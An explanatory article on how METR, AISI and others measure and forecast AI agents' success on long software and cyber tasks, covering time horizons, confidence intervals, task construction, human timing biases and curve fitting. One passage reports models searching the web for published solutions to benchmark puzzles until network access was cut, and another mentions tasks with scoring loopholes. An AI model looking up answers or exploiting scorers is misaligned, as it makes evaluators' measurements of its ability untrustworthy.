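# Forecasting AI success rates on long, multi-step technical tasks

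## What a success rate on a long task means

Researchers who test AI increasingly want to know how likely a system is to finish a long technical task on its own, such as repairing a large program or working through a cybersecurity exercise that would take an expert many hours. They give the system a fixed set of tasks, record which ones it completes, and fit a statistical model to the results to estimate the chance of success on tasks of a given length. Some also project this chance for systems that do not yet exist.

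Two organisations have produced much of the public evidence. METR, a research non-profit, works mainly with software tasks and set out its method in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Both write partly for policymakers. Many AI developers have promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities (Kwa et al., 2025), so measurement errors can lead to the wrong safeguards.

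### Agents, runs and tasks

A language model only produces text. To work on a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps a record of what has happened, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and a success rate always measures the agent as a whole. When METR moved its tests to a new software platform, it compared five models on both platforms and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old scaffold (METR, 2026).

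A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The agent starts afresh and works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Unless researchers state otherwise, each run counts as either a success or a failure, and the success rate is the share of runs that succeed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR currently does six runs per task. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, the best single run completed 22 of 32 steps. All-or-nothing scoring would count it as a failure, the same as a run that stalled at the start, whereas partial credit for completed steps would record the difference.

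A task suite is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers measure agents. A task family is a group of similar tasks within a suite whose results tend to be correlated. For example, one of METR's families consists of building crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can build a small crossword has a better than average chance of building a larger one.

Each task also has a human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers either measure or estimate this time. It describes the task, not the agent's working speed. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time also depends on who does the task. On a handful of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

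Cybersecurity tests come in two main forms. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must complete many steps in sequence. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) contrasts the two on this point, since a range also tests whether an agent can combine separate skills in one campaign. AISI has two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which would take an expert an estimated 14 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has 7 steps.

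### Four quantities under one name

"The agent succeeds 60% of the time" can refer to four quantities. The narrowest is the success rate on one task over repeated runs. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a late version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the range Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Those rates, 60% and 30%, are estimates of how often the same agent would succeed on each range if AISI kept running it. A single run would have been a poor guide to either rate. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested frontier systems on a larger set of ranges, also reports unstable results across repeated runs.

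An average over a suite of tasks is different from the success rate on a single task. Mythos Preview averages 45% over the two ranges, but that isn't its rate on either one. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, but METR found that it always solved around a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If each task had been a coin flip, an agent with six runs per task would have succeeded on all six for only about one task in 64. So most of GPT-5's failures depended on which task it faced, and comparatively few on luck within a run. A suite average also depends on how researchers weight the tasks. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

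A reader usually wants to know the expected success rate on a new task of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to estimate it, which is to treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The suite average then also serves as the estimate for new tasks, but with more uncertainty, because a different draw of tasks would have given a different average. The random draw is an idealisation. METR had no rigid selection rule when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and it thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Even with a perfect sample, the expected rate is an average over new tasks, and the next two-hour task that someone gives GPT-5 may well be one that it always solves or never solves.

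All three of these are estimates, because researchers can run the agent and improve the answer with more data. The success rate of a model that does not yet exist is a forecast. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal figures put its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks at 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. Both are estimates, since OpenAI could test those agents. A figure for the following March also assumes that whatever drove the rise will continue, and more runs in October could not check that assumption. AISI fits an exponential curve to its own results and warns that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Kwa and colleagues do extrapolate, but they attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether test results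 carry over to real work. Their calculated error ranges do not include either source of uncertainty.

### Reading a confidence interval

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole test many times with fresh data and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A wide interval means the data are compatible with very different true values.

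Miller gives a formula for the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of a simple share of successes. If s is the observed success rate over n independent results, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of s. Six successes in ten runs give a standard error of 15 percentage points and an interval from about 30% to 90%. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from about 2% to 58%. These twenty runs do not establish which of the two agents is better at The Last Ones.

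The standard error formula is only a rough approximation at ten runs, and it is useless when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%. If an agent succeeds in all six of six runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%, but an agent with a true rate of 60% would pass all six about one time in twenty.

More runs help only up to a point. Miller splits the uncertainty in a suite average into a part that comes from the agent's inconsistency on each task and a part that comes from the choice of tasks. With n tasks and K runs on each,

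variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n.

Raising K shrinks only the second term in the brackets. In Miller's worked example, where the agent's true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, going from one run per task to six cuts the variance by five-ninths, and unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds. The remaining variance shrinks only with more tasks, and those tasks have to differ from one another. On a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, and task families have the same effect.

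METR needs a more elaborate method because its headline figure is a time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated level such as 50%. METR randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its own data thousands of times, recalculates the horizon each time, and takes the interval from the spread of results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

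Such an interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

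### Why length matters

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Finishing 7 steps | Finishing 32 steps | Finishing 100 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% | under 0.1% | about 7 steps |
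| 95% | 70% | 19% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 87% | 52% | 13% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 93% | 72% | 37% | about 69 steps |

An even chance of finishing 32 steps requires p of about 0.979. The length at which an agent reaches a success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising p from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and so doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time, though the gain looks trivial on a single step. The same relation makes predictions from short tests unreliable. If p is really 96% and a small test puts it at 98%, the predicted success rate on 32 steps is 52% and the actual rate is 27%.

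The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. Under the model, Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on the 32-step range imply a 98.4% success rate per step, while its 3 in 10 on the 7-step range imply only 84%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The steps on the two ranges differ in difficulty.

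The assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others is also wrong. Sinha and colleagues gave models a deliberately easy task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes.

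An agent that notices a mistake and tries something else can do better than pⁿ, while one whose mistakes lead to more mistakes will do worse. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Published results on long tasks are mixed. *LEAD* (2026) describes accuracy that degrades rapidly over long sequences even when every step is simple, while *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a calculation spread over a 196-step transcript as evidence against that pessimism. The formula helps explain why length matters so much, but it is a poor basis for predicting a particular agent's success rate without a model of how the risk of failure changes during the task.

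### Why long tasks are scarce

If the uncertainty shrinks mainly with more tasks, reducing it requires more long tasks, which can't be made by simply joining short ones together. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task has to be a coherent piece of work whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and it still needs clear instructions and a scoring method that an agent cannot exploit. Mistakes are common even after release. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes.

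Timing people on the task costs even more. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two suites that contain METR's longer tasks succeeded, and the success rate on the longest tasks was often below half. Even at a success rate of half, getting three usable timings of an eight-hour task takes about six attempts and up to 48 hours of expert labour. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. AISI had only a few human timings for the six tasks of that length in the suite it uses for its cyber trend.

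Running the agents also takes many tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in that suite but up to 100 million on its ranges, where it expects recent models would do better with even more. Measuring the success rate on one task with ten runs at the higher limit can therefore use a billion tokens. METR has nevertheless kept extending its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Their November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the added tasks are estimates.

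## How the task sets are built

METR bought some of its tasks from outside contributors. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how one contributor designed a task, recruited a playtester to attempt it, and reported the playtester's hours to METR. METR never got a successful timed attempt from anyone else, so the length it lists for that task comes mainly from that playtester's hours. Other tasks in the suite have several careful timings. A success rate "on eight-hour tasks" depends on how each task got into the suite and who decided it takes eight hours.

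### From a proposal to a scored run

Builders first decide what kind of task to accept. Kwa and colleagues looked for realistic tasks that require economically useful skills and that a person with a few years of experience could probably do. They deliberately did not look for the hardest tasks. Builders of some other tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, tested their questions on the best available models and kept the ones the models got wrong. This filter makes models' scores start near zero, so early scores are of little use for comparing models with people.

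For practical reasons, HCAST, METR's main collection, is also limited to tasks that an agent can do by typing commands and editing text. Very few are tasks where a single mistake means failure, partly because collecting successful human timings for such tasks would have been more expensive. An agent's success rate on this suite therefore probably overstates how well it would do on work of that kind.

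Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials, and a program that scores the result. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. In one task, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent receives example files in two data formats and must work out how to convert one to the other and write a script that does it.

The scoring program returns a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks can only score 0 or 1, but others allow partial success. In one eight-hour task, the goal is a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. For such tasks, METR chooses a threshold and counts any run that reaches it as a success. The people METR times on HCAST tasks must reach the same threshold. Automatic scoring makes hundreds of runs practical, but it excludes much open-ended work because a program cannot easily assess whether a design is sensible or a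 report is persuasive.

Someone then has to check that the task is possible. An impossible task gives every agent a success rate of zero, as a very hard one can, so the results alone can't distinguish them. Kwa and colleagues had a person complete each task at least once before using it. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR did not use their completion times. Mistakes still got through, some of which METR corrected in January 2026.

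To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other people. One of the METR paper's authors told the HCAST contributor that the timings alone had cost more than $150,000, and that the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

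Each agent then attempts the task several times. Kwa and colleagues aimed for eight runs per agent on every task. AISI averages the results of five or ten runs on its capture-the-flag challenges, depending on the model.

### METR's suite

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR sorts them into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. The tasks come from three collections.

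| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Where the human time comes from | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed to the moment they answer | 1 |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | about 1 minute to 30 hours | timed contractors, or an estimate | 28 |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | a time limit that METR set | 5 |

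HCAST provides most of the tasks in the suite and nearly all of their variety. It covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The easiest tasks involve looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and the hardest include fixing a subtle bug in a major machine-learning library.

METR wrote SWAA because HCAST had nothing easy enough for early models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute, and a success curve can't be fitted to a model that fails every task. A typical SWAA task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR drafted 71 tasks without testing any AI model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. A METR author has since acknowledged that Anthropic's model Claude wrote many of the tasks. SWAA makes up 29% of the suite's tasks, but when METR left it out, the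 time horizons of current models changed by less than 10%.

RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning. In one, the agent receives a language model with a scrambled component and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can. These problems have no natural finishing point, so METR gave people eight hours to do as well as possible and set the success threshold at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. Succeeding on RE-Bench therefore means matching a typical expert's result after a working day, rather than finishing a defined job as in HCAST. The people who attempted RE-Bench could use AI tools, so the threshold may be higher than an unaided expert would reach.

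METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. Five of the 31 have measured human times. METR did not say which five, but they are probably the RE-Bench tasks, because METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task and could hardly have timed a successful attempt at anything longer. If so, every HCAST task of eight hours or more in the suite has an estimated length, and the only long tasks with "measured" times are ones whose duration METR chose itself.

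Most of the tasks are secret, to reduce the risk that a developer trains a model on them, by accident or on purpose. The instructions and solutions of 34 tasks, or about 15%, are public, with a request not to use them for training. METR's own labels for HCAST apply a stricter standard, separating tasks that only METR has seen from those whose problem, or problem and solution, is online. When the HCAST contributor reanalysed the original 170-task suite using only the HCAST tasks with the strictest label, 32 were left. The two counts are compatible, because a task that METR has never published may still reuse a problem from elsewhere. Even the strictest label depends on trust, since METR could not easily check whether a contributor had reused the same idea elsewhere.

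### AISI's narrow cyber suite

AISI's suite, which it calls the narrow cyber suite, covers a smaller field. In each task, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system, which tests skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). "Narrow" distinguishes these tasks from the cyber ranges, which AISI leaves out of its time horizons because there are only two, too few to relate success to task length.

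Cyber experts completed more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long the tasks take, which it says could be too high or too low. Six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the suite contains nothing as long as The Last Ones, a 14-hour cyber range. Using the suite to predict success on that range would require extrapolating to a longer task and from isolated tasks to connected ones.

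AISI also grades capture-the-flag challenges by the skill they require, using four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Skill levels avoid the false precision of a time estimate such as "nine hours", but they don't measure how much harder one level is than the next. Researchers can therefore report a success rate at each level but cannot say how far beyond "expert" a task lies.

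### Public cyber sets

Researchers outside these organisations need tasks they can download, and many use puzzles from past security competitions. Cybench, one of the best-known collections, consists of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*. Its measure of difficulty is first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to submit a correct answer and ranges from 2 minutes to about 25 hours.

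First-solve times have real advantages. They come from skilled people who were trying hard to win, they cost researchers nothing, and nobody had to guess. They also track difficulty for AI agents to some extent. In the benchmark's original tests, Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, reports, agents using models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview solved no challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. (Models have since moved far past that point.)

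A first-solve time on Cybench is the fastest competitor's time, so a typical expert would usually need longer. If 100 competitors started a challenge together and their times varied as much as METR's timings do, the fastest would finish in about one-seventh of the typical time. In real competitions, teams can shorten the time further by splitting up the work, or lengthen it by leaving a challenge until later while the clock runs. A 25-hour first solve might reflect a day of continuous effort or a puzzle that everyone put off. Hours on Cybench are therefore not directly comparable to hours in METR's suite.

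Cybench has too few easy tasks to track older models. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) therefore combined five task sets, with tasks that take between half a second and 25 hours.

| Set | Tasks used | Range of human times | Content | Source of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | very short command-line tasks, written by Peters | estimated |
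| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | turning plain English into commands | estimated with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | beginner puzzles | estimated with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | university competition puzzles | estimated with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | professional competition puzzles | first-solve times |

Of the 552 tasks, at most 90 take longer than ten minutes, and all of those are competition puzzles. Only the times for the 40 Cybench tasks come from recorded human performance. For most of the others, Peters estimated some times himself, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate more, reviewed its answers, and repeated the process. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the InterCode and NYU puzzles, so if Cybench's first-solve times are too short, the error carries over into those sets. When a reader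 raised this problem, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason his time horizons were so much lower than METR's. He had hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most of the pages had disappeared.

Public tasks also have public solutions. Peters considered it nearly certain that many of them were in the models' training data, and he caught models searching the web for one several times before he restricted their network access. He also found public tasks that were impossible to solve as supplied. But someone with no institutional access could assemble the set, find its faults and publish the results, which isn't possible with AISI's tasks.

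In November 2025, Peters listed the main weaknesses himself and announced an extension led by Jack Payne. The plan was to run each model three to five times per task instead of once, pay a security professional for time estimates, and add two task sets built from vulnerabilities in real software. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, and CyberGym has 1,507, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit.

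The 2026 Lyptus study covers seven benchmarks, the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated its time estimates (Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). It has 291 tasks, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* also reports. That is little more than half as many as Peters used in 2025, although CyberGym alone could have supplied five times the Lyptus total. Extra cybersecurity tasks are easy to find, but expert judgement about how long they take is scarcer, and the smaller set is probably better for relating success to human time.

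### How a task gets its human time

When at least one timed person has completed a HCAST task, METR lists the geometric mean of the successful times. For n successful attempts that took t₁, t₂, …, tₙ,

listed time = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean treats errors as ratios, so someone who takes twice the typical time cancels out someone who takes half of it. Kwa and colleagues chose it because human times tend to be spread this way, and a few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average. They also found that it predicts AI models' results better.

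When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The researcher may use less controlled attempts from the quality check and completion times for similar tasks.

Counting only successful attempts can make a task's listed time too short. Suppose six people attempt a task that would take them 2, 3, 5, 7, 12 and 20 hours, given unlimited time and patience. The geometric mean of all six times is 6.1 hours. With an eight-hour limit, only the first four people finish, and the listed time falls to 3.8 hours. If the seven-hour person also gives up early because another task seems an easier way to earn money, the listed time falls to 3.1 hours, about half the true figure.

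The error can be far larger. The HCAST contributor imagined one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times for both are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so METR's method would list both at about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be about 4.8 and 38 hours. Because the method counts only successful attempts, the listed times don't reflect that 78% of people would finish the first task within the limit and only 7% would finish the second.

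Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias but defend the choice. They had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time. They also thought that many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored, or were paid in a way that rewarded giving up quickly, none of which has much to do with how hard the task would be for an AI agent. Their data partly support the point about payment. When they calculated a time horizon for the timed people as if they were an AI agent, it was about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for eight. Professionals with five years' experience can presumably do more than that. But if people failed because a task needs a lucky guess, an agent would face the same obstacle, and leaving out the failures makes the task look easier than it is. The bias is worst on the longest timed tasks, where people failed most often.

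The time listed for a short task can overstate the work involved. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task listed at ten minutes may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

### How far off the times are

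METR measured the noise in its human times by comparing people who completed the same task. It modelled each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. About 80% of single timings fell within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length, so one person's time on a two-hour task would usually be between 40 minutes and six hours. Averaging reduces this noise because the spread of the geometric mean shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With METR's figures, three successful timings narrow the 80% range to a factor of about 1.8.

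To check the accuracy of its length estimates, METR used tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed a timed attempt. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so an eight-hour estimate is compatible with a true length of two to 32 hours. A second estimate doesn't help much if both people are guessing from the same evidence. METR could only check tasks that somebody eventually finished. Estimates for tasks nobody has finished, which include some of the longest, could have larger errors.

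The contributor's own task has an easy version and a hard version, and METR's data list the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* presents this as a reason to distrust the estimates. It also notes that METR paid both the contributor and the playtester more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor insists that both of them were honest, and estimation error alone could explain the reversal. If the hard version takes twice as long, and the two estimates have independent errors of the size that METR measured, about one pair in three would come out in the wrong order.

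Timings and estimates also tend to be wrong in opposite directions. Counting only successes makes the timed tasks look too short. The longest estimates are likely to be long partly because someone guessed too high, and METR thinks most of its longest tasks are overestimated for this reason. Since the timed tasks are mostly shorter and the estimated ones mostly longer, the two biases together exaggerate the difference in length between short and long tasks. An agent that moves from three-hour to twelve-hour tasks may have improved by less than a factor of four.

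To test whether the estimates mattered, the contributor repeated the original paper's analysis with only the timed tasks, and the trend hardly changed. METR's estimates may have been good, or agents at the time may have solved the estimated tasks so rarely that it made little difference whether METR listed them at 10 hours or at 40. By January 2026, the suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete, so low success rates would no longer keep errors in the estimates from affecting the results.

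## From test results to a success curve and a time horizon

For each task in its suite, METR has a human time and the share of an agent's runs that succeeded. It uses these to estimate a success curve, which gives the agent's predicted success rate at any human time, and then reads the time horizon off the curve. Time Horizon 1.1 uses the original paper's method, so horizons from the two versions differ mainly in the tasks used to estimate them.

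### The formula

For one agent and one task, Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success in a single run as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the task's human time and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Large negative numbers give a value near 0, large positive numbers give a value near 1, and zero gives exactly one half. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, measured in the same units as t. When t = h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. The agent's slope, β, sets how quickly its predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

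The same formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If the slope β is 1, each doubling halves the odds, and if it is 0.6, each doubling cuts them by about a third. Only ratios of length matter, so going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers an agent's odds by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours. METR's data roughly support this. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rate averaged over all models fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, which accounted for about four-fifths of the variation.

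For an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, slopes of 0.6 and 1 give these predictions:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 98% |
| 32 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 73% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 31% | 21% |

The two agents have the same time horizon, but the one with the shallower success curve fails more short tasks and solves more very long ones.

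### Fitting the curve and reading off a horizon

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)).

The sum runs over all tasks. For each task, S is the share of the agent's runs that succeeded, p is the formula's prediction, and w is the weight, 1/√n for a task from a family of n tasks. METR fits each agent separately, so one agent's results never change another's horizon.

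The logarithms heavily penalize confident mistakes. Suppose the formula predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks, but the agent succeeds in only 90% of runs. The average log-likelihood per run is then −0.69, about the same as if the formula had predicted 50% for every task. A prediction of 90% would have scored −0.33.

Once METR has h and β, it can find the horizon at any success level p by solving the formula for t:

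p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, up from 289 on the smaller suite. If the slope β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 320 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 32 minutes, where 0.25 is 1/p − 1 at p = 0.8. For a task that takes a person 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, t/h is 3.75 and (t/h)^β is about 2.21, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 2.21), or about 31%.

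The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope β. In the original paper, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. A slope of 0.6 gives a ratio of about ten.

The formula gives a horizon for any success level, even without data to support it. The 20% horizon in this example is about 54 hours, although the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. The 99% horizon is 9 seconds. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could succeed on more than 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

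Because the curve has only two parameters, its horizons also depend on one another. Suppose the agent in the example improves on very long tasks, and the best fit moves to h = 480 minutes and β = 0.5. Its predicted success on 20-hour tasks rises from 31% to 39%, but its 80% horizon falls from 32 minutes to 30, even if it does no worse on short tasks. METR's author acknowledges this problem and would recommend a more flexible curve to anyone with a large enough set of tasks. METR kept the two-parameter model because it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, wanted readers to understand the method, and had added the 80% horizon mostly as a check. Computing time also mattered, since reproducing the full analysis takes something like 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

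### What the horizon is not

A time horizon of five hours describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long a person would need to do them. It does not mean that an agent can work alone for five hours, which METR lists as the first misreading to avoid. An agent with that horizon might finish a five-hour task in under an hour, or run all night on a one-hour task and fail. MIT Technology Review also found that people often misinterpreted the original plot, according to Newsroom America.

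People also cannot safely hand an agent every task shorter than its horizon. In the worked example, the agent fails about one in three two-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

The task times are also those of people new to the work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's job. Most of that job also isn't self-contained or automatically scored.

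AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in AISI's own test setup with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would have an 80% chance of success on cyber tasks that take a human 16 minutes, if the tasks are "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". Saying only that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "has a 16-minute cyber horizon" leaves out the test setup, the token limit, the success rate and the kind of task, and changing any of these could change the number.

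### How much the result depends on the curve

METR had no theory that success must follow a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, which applied the method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve a convenient form rather than a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. This agreement supports broad comparisons between models, but the curves could still give considerably different horizons for any one model.

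The method has also contained a plain mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR did not maximise the log-likelihood alone. It maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting a penalty like this is called regularisation, and statisticians use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here, the penalty discouraged steep slopes, so every curve came out flatter than the results warranted. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task for a strong agent, which solves most of the suite, and at a shorter task for a weak one. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the fix.

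In work for METR published that month, Alexander Barry checked whether other reasonable choices would also move the results. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours. In one test, he changed only the results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

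This happens because fitting a logistic curve heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail even trivial ones, so the fit uses a shallower slope to make those failures less improbable. The real Opus 4.6 figures imply a slope of about 0.6, which gives a predicted failure rate of nearly 2% on one-minute tasks. With the short failures removed, the slope rises to between 0.9 and 1, and the predicted failure rate at one minute drops to roughly a quarter of a percent. The shallower curve also stays higher on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on many very long tasks would have pulled it back down, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because its horizon was closest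 to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

A few failures on tasks that take seconds or minutes can therefore add hours to a headline figure, which is hard to defend as a measure of ability on long tasks. Barry tried several ways around the problem:

- multiply every prediction by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has some chance of failure
- use an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% and 100% more slowly than the logistic
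- minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which makes confident mistakes less costly
- give all agents the same slope
- borrow a Weibull curve from survival analysis, treating a failure as a death
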